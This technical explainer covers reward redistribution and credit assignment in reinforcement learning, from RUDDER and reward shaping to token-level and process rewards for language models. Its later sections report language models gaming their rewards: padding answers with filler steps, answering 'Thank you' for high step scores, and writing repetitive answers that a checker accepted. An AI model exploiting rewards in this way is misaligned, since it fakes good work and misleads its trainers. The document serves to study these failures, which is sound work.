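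The reward at each step also depends on the previous state and action. Suppose the chance of success was 0.5 after the last action, and a lucky event then raises it to 0.8. The next reward includes that 0.3 increase whatever the program does next. In a policy-gradient update, this amount works like a baseline, because the lucky event came before the program chose its action.

A redistribution is optimal only for the policy whose action values it uses. Suppose the first step also offers a safe option that always returns 0.6. While the program picks its second choice at random, a first choice of 1 is worth 0.5, so the safe option is better. Later, the program learns to pick 1 at the second step 90% of the time, which raises the value of a first choice of 1 to 0.9. If the redistributed rewards have not been updated, that choice still earns 0.5 immediately, plus an expected 0.4 at the second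 step. The program will then switch from the safe option if it learns from the sum of both rewards, but not if it counts only the immediate one.

### The condition on later actions

Another version of the two-choice task gives the entire reward at the first step. An episode with two 1s receives 1 for its first choice and 0 for its second, and every other episode receives 0 for both. Each episode's total reward is unchanged, so this version is return-equivalent to the original.

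PPO will not solve it. A first choice of 1 earns 0.5 on average, and a first choice of 0 earns nothing, so the program learns to pick 1 first. But the reward-to-go from the second choice is always zero, whether that choice is 1 or 0, so the second choice stays random and the success rate stops at 50%.

A different placement of the same total reward trains the program to give the wrong answer. In this placement, if both choices are 1, the program receives 2 at the first step and −1 at the second, which still adds up to 1. But the reward-to-go from the second choice is now −1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one.

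In both placements, the first reward depends on the second choice, which breaks the condition that allowed the policy gradient to drop earlier rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution causal if the expected reward it assigns to each step depends only on events up to and including that step. A designer who uses reward-to-go, as PPO does, needs the redistribution to be causal as well as to preserve the total reward. REINFORCE would still learn both choices if it credited every action with the whole return, but with more noise.

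RUDDER's redistributed rewards meet the condition when the prediction error is added at the last step, because each prediction uses only the steps so far. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also used a version that spreads the error evenly over all the steps. Early rewards then depend on the final return, and therefore on later actions, but this does little harm if the predictions are good.

### What redistribution adds to a critic

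With the final correction in place, the payments from step t onward add up to

G − (the prediction just before step t),

where G is the episode's return. All the predictions in between cancel. That earlier prediction cannot depend on the action at step t, so it acts as a baseline, as the potential does in shaping. If the algorithm adds up all the later payments, redistribution changes only the noise in its updates, however wrong the network is.

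Redistribution can do more when the algorithm gives later rewards less weight, as GAE does when λ is below 1. If λ = 0 and a new critic predicts zero everywhere, the first choice in the example gets no credit with the original reward, but immediately gets 0.5 or 0 with the redistributed one.

PPO's critic could supply the same information. If the only reward comes at the end, the critic's one-step error at each earlier step is V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), which is also a change in predicted return. In the two-choice task, an exact critic would produce the same advantages as RUDDER. RUDDER's practical advantage therefore depends on whether its network learns useful predictions sooner than the critic does.

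Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that it does, partly because an LSTM makes similar errors at neighbouring steps, and these cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. They say they first tried using an LSTM as an ordinary value function and failed. On one artificial task, its errors were still too large for that purpose by the time RUDDER had solved it. They did not include those results in the paper.

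Neither approach helps until the program has produced different outcomes. In the Atari experiments described below, RUDDER's network started training only after the program had stored at least 32 samples and produced different returns.

### Discounting

Moving a reward to a different step changes its discounted value. Suppose one option gives 0.5 immediately and another gives 1 after 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the delayed reward is worth about 0.37, so the immediate one is better. If a designer moves the delayed reward to the first step without reducing it, it is worth 1 and the best policy changes. To preserve the discounted return, the designer must multiply a reward by γᵏ when moving it k steps earlier.

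*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides an episode's outcome among the actions using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a result among the players who produced it. The outcome is already a discounted sum, so the paper adds up the shares without discounting them again. It states that multiplying each action's gradient by its own share gives the same expected policy gradient as multiplying it by the whole outcome.

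Discounting can also weaken the correction of a mistake. Suppose the predictor wrongly assigns a reward of 0.5 to a move that never leads to success, and the final correction subtracts it 100 steps later. Without discounting, the move's return is 0. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32, which exceeds a genuine reward of 0.3. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), which places rewards according to a learned graph of what explains the outcome, runs this risk because it preserves the undiscounted total but allows the policy optimiser to apply a discount afterwards. If the redistributed rewards are optimal for the current policy, the later ones average zero and discounting them does not bias the update.

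In physical control tasks, discounting also makes the value of a delayed reward depend on the length of the time step. At γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a spacecraft's flight keeps 37% of its value if the flight is divided into 100 steps, but 13% if the same flight is divided into 200. *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks* (2025) used PPO with a redistribution formula designed to remove this effect. The formula assigns the final reward to states along the trajectory so that the discounted reward at a given state does not depend on the number of steps. It does not require a prior solution to the problem or a reference trajectory.

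### Prediction errors and spurious credit

Suppose the network in the two-choice task mistakenly lowers its prediction from 0.25 to 0.1 after a first choice of 1 and raises it to 0.4 after a first choice of 0. A learner that relies on the immediate redistributed rewards will move towards choosing 0 first. The final correction restores the missing reward, but this learner gives it no weight. Lowering λ to benefit from redistribution therefore also makes the policy more vulnerable to the network's errors.

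Leaving out the final correction is riskier. The episode's total reward is then whatever the network predicts at the end, so a policy can score well by producing unsuccessful episodes for which the network predicts a high return. The redistributed reward becomes a proxy reward, and return-equivalence no longer guarantees that the optimal policies stay the same.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that redistributing rewards can introduce spurious ones. They also say that RUDDER may not help when rewards are not delayed, because its network takes extra time to train. They add that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences.

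### RUDDER on artificial tasks

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three main artificial tasks, each meant to expose a weakness of existing methods. They measured how many episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best return. The learners stored action values in a table and did not use policy gradients.

In the first task, the program could defuse a bomb for a reward that came at the end, or run away and collect small immediate rewards. In the second, only the first choice mattered, but random events afterwards added large amounts to the final reward. RUDDER learned faster than every method it was compared with on both tasks, over 100 trials each.

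The third task, Trace-Back, tested how fast reward information travels back to early actions. Opening with up and then right gave a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end. Any other opening gave 50 immediately and nothing later. The remaining moves were random. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to solve the task, with the best of three potentials shown for the two shaping methods.

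| Method | Delay of 6 steps | Delay of 10 steps | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 996 | 1,186 | 1,049 |
| Look-back advice | 4,036 | 10,982 | 35,852 |
| Potential-based shaping | 11,397 | 37,033 | 170,455 |
| Q-learning with λ = 0.9 | 14,720 | 44,017 | 186,874 |

Look-back advice is a form of shaping whose potential depends on actions as well as states. The potentials for both shaping methods came from RUDDER's predictions and redistributed rewards, so their slower learning was not due to a lack of information. Both methods left the original reward at the end of the episode, and the learner still had to propagate it back step by step.

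Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that RUDDER's advantage grows exponentially with the delay, but over the delays in the table, the time Q-learning needed grew only slightly faster than the square of the delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also left the Monte Carlo method, which learns directly from complete returns, out of the comparison, and they acknowledge that it would solve Trace-Back very quickly. PPO with λ close to 1 also relies mostly on observed rewards, so the gaps in the table probably overstate how much PPO would gain from RUDDER.

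In a separate policy-gradient comparison on Trace-Back, PPO with RUDDER learned much faster than PPO with GAE alone. RUDDER did slightly better with GAE than without it.

### RUDDER with PPO on 52 Atari games

The largest test added RUDDER to PPO with GAE on 52 Atari games. Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained PPO with and without RUDDER for 200 million game frames, using three random seeds per game. They tuned the settings for the PPO baseline and used the same ones for RUDDER.

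The policy network had two critic outputs, one for the original reward and one for the redistributed reward. PPO used a weighted average of the two resulting advantage estimates. The weight on the redistributed reward depended on how well the LSTM predicted the return at the end of a sequence. On a scale where the largest possible error was 10, the weight was one half at an error of 1 and zero at an error of 2 or more. To save computing time, the LSTM processed play in pieces of 512 steps.

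RUDDER had the higher average score over training in 32 games and the baseline in 20. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and the baseline in 23, but their full results show that two of those 23 were ties, including Pong, where both reached the maximum score. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 21 would happen about a third of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence of a general improvement.

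The gains were clearer in four games that they selected because high scores depend on delayed rewards.

| Game | PPO final score | PPO with RUDDER | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 | +241% |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 | +197% |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 | +195% |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 | +65% |

In Bowling, points arrive only after a turn of more than 200 frames, and RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. In Seaquest, it rewarded surfacing to refill the submarine's oxygen. With three seeds per game, the exact percentages are uncertain, but all four changes are large and in the expected direction.

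RUDDER also did much worse in some games, with final scores 77% lower in Gopher, 54% lower in Hero and 42% lower in Qbert. Arjona-Medina and colleagues traced most failures to the LSTM, which produced spurious rewards in Hero, overfitted to the first levels of Qbert and suffered from explaining away in Double Dunk. In Montezuma's Revenge, both versions scored zero because they never found a reward to redistribute.

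### Equal shares

The simplest redistribution gives every step of an episode the same reward, without trying to find the important actions. In *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020), each step receives (1 − γ) times the return, which is 1% of the return when γ = 0.99. This reward does not change if the environment delays its own rewards.

Equal shares depend on the final return, and therefore on later actions, so they don't suit a reward-to-go estimator. In the two-choice task, a success would give a reward of 0.5 at each step. The second choice would then have an advantage of +0.25 or −0.25, half the correct size. The program would still learn the second choice, but more slowly.

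If episodes differ in length, dividing each return equally among the steps can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose that at step 10 the program can finish with a return of 1 or continue to step 100 and finish with a return of 0.5. Each step then receives 0.1 in the short episode and 0.005 in the long one. The rewards from step 10 onward total 0.1 for finishing, which is the better action, and 91 × 0.005 = 0.455 for continuing.

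### Learning a reward for each state and action

Another approach learns a fixed reward for each state and action so that the rewards in an episode add up to the return. Such a reward cannot depend on later actions, so it avoids the problem with reward-to-go. How closely the rewards add up to the return depends on how well the model fits.

A perfect fit also doesn't determine how the reward is divided between the steps. In the two-choice task, the model could assign c to a first choice of 1, and then 1 − c to a second choice of 1 or −c to a second choice of 0. Any value of c gives the right totals, but with c = 0 the model only recreates the original delayed reward.

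*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) trains a model to reconstruct an episode's return from K randomly chosen steps. Random sampling penalises differences between the rewards of individual steps, which pushes the model to spread the return across steps. When K = 1, the method reduces to uniform redistribution. A larger K lets the model use more of the episode at once.

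With K = 1 and episodes of equal length, the best fit gives each action the average return of the episodes that contained it, divided by the number of steps. This can change which policy is best. For example, if the two-choice task also has a safe option worth 0.8 and the data come from random second choices, the safe route earns 0.4 per step, or 0.8 in total. Choosing 1 twice earns 0.25 and then 0.5, or 0.75 in total, although its true return is 1. If the policy improves and makes the right second choice 90% of the time, new data raise that total to 0.95. The model therefore needs fresh data as the policy changes.

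### Causal methods and help from language models

A learned reward can also come to depend on features unrelated to the outcome. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a causal method by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that tries to filter out irrelevant parts of the state before assigning reward. The paper's own method, LaRe, gets this filter from a language model.

LaRe prompts GPT-4o with a description of the task and the state to write a program that calculates several measures of performance for each state and action. GPT-4o writes several candidate programs and combines them into an improved version. LaRe runs that version on random states and actions and sends any error messages back to GPT-4o until the code works. A small network then learns to combine the measures into a reward for each step, with the episode's return as its training target.

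Qu and colleagues report that LaRe assigned credit better than earlier redistribution methods, and that on some tasks its policies outperformed those trained on the environment's own step-by-step rewards. This can happen because a reward that defines success correctly may still be hard to learn from. In their simulated robot tasks, the policies trained on step-by-step rewards used TD3, not PPO. LaRe's rewards add up only approximately to the original return, so they lack RUDDER's guarantee of preserving the optimal policies.

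### A direct test against RUDDER

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) compares RUDDER with a method that looks for decisions that affect the state. The test task is a version of RUDDER's introductory example, in which the program decides whether to repair a watch and learns the profit 50 steps later. The new method uses a statistical test to find which parts of the state change with the program's actions. It then averages the returns that followed each relevant decision.

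Over 20 random seeds, the new method needed an average of 1,532 episodes to reach about 95% correct decisions, while RUDDER needed 3,327, a statistically significant difference. One run of the new method took 7,757 episodes, and the other 19 averaged about 1,205, close to the fastest run's 1,196. The method suits small tasks where the whole state is observable, and it estimates action values directly, so the result does not show that it would improve PPO.

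Selvakumar also tested a related idea with PPO's clipped objective, on a language model that completes tasks with software tools. This version gave more credit to tool calls that changed something, and the success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.8%, which matches 17 and 22 successes in 48 attempts. Each version had only one training run, so chance could explain the gain, and Selvakumar presents it as a demonstration. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's approach at a finer scale, to segments of a language model's written reasoning.

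## Rewarding tokens and reasoning steps in language models

During training, a language model usually gets one score for a whole answer, even if the answer runs to thousands of tokens. The trainer can leave that score on the last token, spread it over all the tokens, or add separate scores for each reasoning step or turn of a conversation. Spreading the score redistributes the existing reward, so each answer's total can stay the same. Separate scores add new information but give the policy another reward to exploit.

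When a long answer is scored at its last token, PPO gives the early tokens almost no credit for the score until the critic has learned to predict it. This is because GAE, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, gives a one-step error 100 tokens later a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. GRPO gives every token in the answer the same credit for the score.

### Spreading the score by attention

The score often comes from a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use something the reward model computes anyway. To produce its score, the model's last layer combines information from all the tokens, and its attention weights determine how much each token contributes. Attention-based credit rescales these weights to add up to 1 over the answer and gives token t the reward

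βαₜr, plus (1 − β)r if t is the last token,

where r is the whole score, αₜ is the attention weight of token t and β is the share of the score to spread.

Chan and colleagues compared this with leaving the score at the end and with giving every token an equal share of it, using the same PPO settings for all three. The table shows the average reward during training, with 95% intervals.

| Task | Attention | End only | Equal shares |
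|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summarising posts | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Answering a user | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

On film reviews, attention-based credit reached end-only training's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries, the three methods performed too similarly to rank. For answers to users, dividing the score equally gave most of the improvement, so spreading the score mattered more there than how it was divided. In comparisons judged by a language model, answers from attention-based credit were preferred to those from end-only training 69% of the time.

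The length of the reviews made a large difference. When Chan and colleagues forced the reviews to be 140 to 160 tokens long, runs that gave the reward only at the end often failed, while runs that spread it across tokens in either way remained stable. They did not search extensively for PPO settings that might have prevented these failures.

### What the invariance proof leaves out

Chan and colleagues argue that attention-based credit is potential-based shaping and so preserves the optimal policy. Their potential for a partly written answer is the final reward r times the sum of the attention weights on its tokens so far. Adding token t, with attention weight αₜ, raises the potential by αₜr, which is the reward they want to add.

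But this potential does not meet the conditions of the standard theorem. A potential must depend only on the state, which here is the prompt and the text so far. Both r and the attention weights come from the finished answer, so the same opening words can have different potentials in different answers. The potential must also be zero at the end, but this one equals r.

The optimal policy stays the same for a simpler reason. In the version that the proof covers, the spread reward is added to the original one, so each answer's total is 2r. In the mixed version above, the total is r for every β. Both totals rank all policies in the same order. This argument also covers β = 1, which Chan and colleagues leave out of their proof. Doubling the reward matters if the trainer also subtracts a KL penalty, because the penalty then has half the weight relative to the reward.

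Keeping the total reward the same does not guarantee good updates, because the reward for an early token now depends on later ones. Suppose, in an example derived from the formula rather than taken from the paper, that β = 1 and an answer has four tokens with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the last token alone decides whether the answer scores 1 or 0, its reward-to-go is 0.1 or 0. The update has the right direction but is a tenth as strong as it would be if the token received the full score.

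Spreading the score over the tokens can also push training in the wrong direction, because the weights change with the text. Suppose one possible last token brings the score to 1 and has a weight of 0.1, while another brings it to 0.8 and has a weight of 0.5. Their rewards-to-go are 0.1 and 0.4, so training favours the token with the lower score. Lowering β below 0.4, which leaves more of the score at the end, fixes this example. On film reviews, however, Chan and colleagues found that the reward rose steadily as they increased β, so the distortion did not outweigh the benefits there.

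Attention weights are never negative, so when they are used to divide a score among tokens, every token gets a reward with the same sign as the whole score. A good sentence in a bad answer is therefore penalised along with the rest.

### Paying for changes in the reward model's score

A reward model can also score an unfinished answer. In *RED*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) score the text up to each token and use the change in score as that token's reward. Suppose the prompt alone scores 0.1 and the scores after each of the next three tokens are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The tokens' rewards are then 0.5, −0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 0.7, the final score minus the prompt's score. Every answer to this prompt has the same 0.1 subtracted, so ranking the answers by total reward gives the same order as ranking them by final score.

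RED fits the shaping theorem, with the reward model's score for the text so far as its potential. The potential drops to zero when the answer ends, so the last token receives the full score minus the score just before it, as the theorem requires. As with RUDDER, it can affect more than the noise in the updates only when λ is below 1 and the critic is still inaccurate.

The reward model learned from complete answers, so its scores for fragments may be unreliable. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding random noise to the token rewards and adjusting the last token's reward to correct the total. RED still did better than ordinary PPO when the noise was as large as the normal variation between an answer's token rewards.

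They also trained three language models to answer questions. The last two columns below show how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer minus how often it preferred the starting model's, in percentage points.

| Base model | Score, PPO | Score, attention | Score, RED | GPT-4, PPO | GPT-4, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 | +12.5 | +13.0 |
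| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.155 | not reported | 4.504 | +6.5 | +5.0 |

RED raised the reward model's score every time, but GPT-4 evaluations showed a clear improvement in only one of the three models, so optimising a proxy reward better does not always produce better answers. Li and colleagues report results for attention-based credit on two models, and it did worse than ordinary PPO on both. This suggests that Chan and colleagues' gains depend on the task or the reward model.

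The clearest warning came from a task with one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. With RLOO, which has no critic and compares each answer with others to the same prompt, RED raised LLaMA-7B's helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe answers fell from 44% to 37%.

### Credit for turns in a conversation

In a long conversation, a whole turn may be a more natural unit to reward than a token. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to agree on plans with a partner who has private information. For example, Maya asks Leo for help with a presentation, and the right plan depends on whether Maya can attend. At the end, each side records the plan. The model earns 0.8 if the records match and satisfy both sides' private conditions, and 0.2 if the conversation supports the plan.

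Every scenario has a second version in which one private fact is different, so no plan works in both. After each turn, the training software prompts the model, outside the conversation, for the plan it would record now. The potential is 0.25 if this plan works. Once the private fact is available in both versions, the potential rises by another 0.10 if the model's plan from the other version would fail here, and falls by 0.10 if only the other plan would work.

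Kang and colleagues set the potential to zero at the start and the end. If it is 0.25 after the first turn and 0.35 after the second, and the conversation ends with a reward of 1, the three shaped rewards are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65, which still add up to 1. The potential depends partly on another conversation, but the two run separately, so nothing the model writes in one can affect the other. PPO then uses the shaped rewards with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95.

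The trained model succeeded on 28.3% of 240 test tasks, compared with 25.0% for ordinary PPO, 26.3% for GRPO and 20.4% before training. It solved eight more tasks than PPO, but each method was trained only once, so the difference could be due to chance. When Kang and colleagues shuffled the credit between turns, the model succeeded on 26.3% of tasks, five fewer tasks than with the correct timing. The method generated about 12.5% more text than PPO during training and processed another two million input tokens to produce the tentative plans.

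### Scoring each reasoning step

RED and the turn-level potential both start from a score for the finished result. A process reward model instead scores each reasoning step, usually by estimating whether it is correct. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained theirs on PRM800K, a dataset of maths solutions in which people labelled individual steps. Researchers can also label steps automatically by continuing from a step many times and checking the final answers, but this takes a lot of computation.

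These models work well for choosing between finished answers. Cheng and colleagues' model chose one of 1,024 answers to each MATH problem and was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for choosing the most common answer. Training is a harder test because the policy can change its answers to get higher scores.

A step can also be correct but useless, such as restating the question. Setlur and colleagues (2024) proposed rewarding progress instead, measured as the change a step makes in the chance of reaching the right answer. A step that raises this chance from 0.5 to 0.6 receives a reward of 0.1, and restating the question receives none. RUDDER uses the same kind of reward.

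PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues (2025), avoids step labels. It trains a reward model only on whether final answers are right, then computes each token's reward from the ratio of the probabilities that this model and a reference model give it. The logarithms of these ratios add up to a score for the whole answer, so labels for whole answers are enough to train the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the high cost of labelling steps as the motive for this approach. Cheng and colleagues note that methods of this kind still rely heavily on problems with known answers.

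### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used PPO to train a small Qwen2 model on MATH. When they added a process reward for each step to the reward for a right answer, accuracy ended up lower than with the right-answer reward alone. The number of steps rose sharply, and the model began to write steps of a single word or an emoji. In one answer, such steps scored 0.12 to 0.20 each, but there were so many that the return reached 146.

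The problem is that even a low positive score adds to the return. The table compares four ways to combine step scores, using invented numbers and no separate reward for a right answer. For the last column, the chance of success starts at 0.5 and ends at 1 or 0.

| Answer and step scores | Sum | Clipped at 0.9 | Minimum | Change in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right: 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | −0.1 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
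| Right, plus five repeated steps at 0.9 | 7.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Wrong: 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 2.0 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, plus five repeated steps at 0.9 | 6.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| "Thank you.": 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

With the sum, a padded wrong answer scores higher than a concise right one. Adding 1 for a right answer raises the concise answer's score to 3.6, still well below the padded answer's 6.5. The other three rules remove the benefit of repetition.

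Gao and colleagues propose two repairs, clipping and Delta. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero, so steps that score above the threshold earn nothing and those below it lose reward. Delta uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps and drops the last step's score. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so the total stays bounded however many steps there are. Gao and colleagues report that both repairs consistently stabilised training on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

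Neither repair guarantees the same optimal policy. Suppose a hard problem needs five steps, and the process reward model scores each at 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, each step loses 0.3, so the total loss is 1.5, which is more than the reward of 1 for the right answer. If the two rewards have equal weight, giving up at once earns more reward than solving the problem. A smaller weight on the step scores would fix this case.

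The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process reward as the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct. This also stops padding, because the logarithm is never positive and a filler step with probability 0.98 lowers the total reward by about 0.02. Necessary steps reduce it too, so the reward favours solutions with few steps.

### Judging an answer by its worst step

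PURE, a method from Cheng and colleagues, bases returns on the lowest step score, because earlier work had often used that score to choose between finished answers. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest score, then sums the weighted scores as usual. A parameter, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the weights differ. At that setting, step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 put 99.8% of the weight on the 0.2.

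When all the scores are positive, this definition can make training favour a worse step over a better one. Suppose the worst step so far scored 0.2. A later step that scores 0.9 gets a return of zero, but one that scores 0.1 becomes the new worst step and gets a return of 0.1. This happens because an earlier step's reward depends on what comes later, as it does with attention-based credit. If errors have negative scores, as in Cheng and colleagues' example, a bad new step gets a negative return, so training no longer favours it.

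In their experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed step scores collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Training with the minimum step score remained stable for more than 200 updates and reached 49.3%. But around update 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. This happened in every run that used only process rewards.

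### How policies exploit step scores

Cheng and colleagues describe three reward exploits. In one, a model rewarded with the sum of its step scores learned to write steps that planned a solution, which scored well, and to leave out the solution itself, where it might make mistakes.

The second exploit came from the baseline, the average step score of other answers to the same problem, which was subtracted from the score of each step. When two answers had the same total score, the one with more steps had more subtracted, so the model learned to write its whole answer as a single step. Subtracting a baseline for each token instead of each step fixed this.

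When trained on the minimum step score, the model sometimes wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these openings high scores even when nothing followed. Taking the minimum does not help, because a harmless one-step reply can score higher than a real solution, which has more chances to contain a doubtful step (last row of the table). To counter this, Cheng and colleagues included some problems with known answers.

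Training can still fail when final answers are checked. In a run with doubled process rewards, the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. A filter that gave these answers no reward helped only a little, because the model produced other forms of repetition that the filter missed.

Other work has found similar failures. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) warns that policies often repeat early steps known to earn partial credit, and subtracts 0.3 from the reward when an answer goes in circles without reaching the right result. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) studied models that write by refining a whole text over several passes. During training, the score from an existing process reward model rose steadily,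 but task performance did not improve. The reward model also often failed to return a valid number, probably because it expected clearly marked steps.

### Estimating step values with fresh rollouts

A trainer can estimate the value of a step without a learned scorer by having the policy finish the answer several times from that point. VinePPO, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, replaces PPO's critic with the average result of these continuations. If three of nine continuations are correct before a step and six of nine are correct after it, the step's estimated advantage is 0.33. This approach suits language models because they can restart from any piece of text.

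These estimates are right on average for the current policy, and they use the same answer checker as the original reward. A filler step that leaves the chance of success unchanged earns nothing on average. The policy can still exploit mistakes in the checker, but there is no separate step scorer to exploit.

However, the estimates are noisy and take a lot of computation. At a 50% chance of success, nine continuations give an estimate with a standard error of 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.24. A step that raises the chance of success by 0.1 will often appear to lower it. For an answer with ten equal steps, nine continuations from the start and from each of the nine points between steps produce about as much text as 50 complete answers. A trainer could use the same computation to generate more answers, each with a single score.

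### When dense rewards are worth the cost

Outcome-only training is a strong baseline for these methods, and it needs only an answer checker. Cheng and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5 as strong reasoning models trained this way, and note that DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts.

Their own experiments are more favourable to dense rewards. The table shows average accuracy on the five maths benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run. For the runs in the last column, a tenth of the training problems had known answers.

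| Base model | Before training | Outcome only | Step scores only | Step scores and some outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training on step scores alone did about as well as training on outcomes alone, and combining the two did best. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination led outcome-only training by five points, but the lead shrinks to less than one point without the AMC23 benchmark, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. On the other two models, the lead without AMC23 is still about 3.5 points.

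Runs with step scores also needed about 30% as many updates to match outcome-only training on MATH-500. That figure leaves out the resources needed to label the steps, train the process reward model and run it on every answer. A trainer who already has a suitable process reward model saves much more than one who has to build it.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, report larger gains. They divide a step's score among its tokens by estimating each token's influence, which is how much the score would change if a blank replaced that token. One backward pass through the reward model gives the estimates for every token in the step. Each token receives the step's score plus a bonus that depends on its share of the influence, and GRPO adds this reward to the advantage from the final answer.

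Wu and colleagues' method raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 48.0% to 53.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 26.4% to 35.8% for LLaMA3.2-3B, compared with ordinary GRPO. They also say that it matched the best accuracy of outcome-only training in a third to a quarter of the steps. Their method both adds a process reward, which ordinary GRPO lacked, and divides its scores between tokens. The gain may come mostly from the information about good reasoning in the reward model's scores and not from how those scores are divided.

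Dense rewards can help most when the model almost never finds the right answer. Outcome-only GRPO gets no signal from a group of wrong answers, but step scores can still show which attempts came closer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* uses step scores this way on a problem whose answer is 117, giving 1 for the right answer, 0.6 for the known near miss 118, and a process reward for any other answer.

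Partial credit can discourage a model from learning a better method once the model can earn that credit reliably. Suppose the correct answer, 117, earns a reward of 1, and the wrong answer 118 earns 0.6. A model that always writes 118 receives 0.6. If a more careful method gives 117 half the time and otherwise earns a process reward of 0.1, its expected reward is only 0.55, so training favours the reliable wrong answer. Reducing the credit for 118 to 0.3 would give the careful method the higher expected reward.

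## Adding novelty bonuses, entropy and reference-model penalties

Designers add some terms to a reward that change which policy is best. A novelty bonus rewards the program for reaching unfamiliar states, an entropy bonus rewards it for keeping its choices random, and a KL penalty penalizes a language model for moving away from its reference model. Training often fails without these terms, so designers look for ways to limit their effect or remove it before training ends.

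### How random network distillation rewards novelty

A program that acts at random almost never scores in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. One widely used remedy is random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018. RND adds a bonus to the reward, computed from two neural networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each game screen into a list of numbers. The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the program visits. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs, so it is small on familiar screens, which the predictor has trained on, and large on new ones.

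The bonus normally shrinks with repeated visits. Suppose a side room gives a bonus of 1 on the first visit and half as much on each later one. The bonuses total less than 2, so they can delay the program but can't keep it there forever. A bonus that stops shrinking can. For example, if part of the game produces a new screen at every step, each with a bonus of 0.03, then with γ = 0.99 staying there is worth 3, which is more than a goal worth 1.

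Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined television whose random pictures a curiosity-driven program never stops watching. Forbes and colleagues describe a version in Montezuma's Revenge known as "dancing with skulls", in which a program trained with RND tends to seek out risky situations. This is probably because the program rarely survives near the skulls, so the predictor gets little practice on those screens.

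### Fading the bonus

The simplest fix is to reduce the bonus to zero during training. In policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), Behboudian and colleagues use advice only to bias the choice of action. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode until it reaches zero. With good advice, they used C = 100 on a 20×20 grid and C = 200 for balancing a pole, after trying several values on each task.

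Forbes and colleagues adapted PIES to PPO by applying the fading weight directly to the RND bonus. They lowered the weight by 1/15,000 at each training iteration, so it reached zero halfway through training. After that, PPO trained only on the original reward, so the best policies were those of the original task. But over 20 runs on Montezuma's Revenge, the average score rose well at first, fell quickly as the weight approached zero, and never recovered, apparently because the program still needed the bonus to keep scoring.

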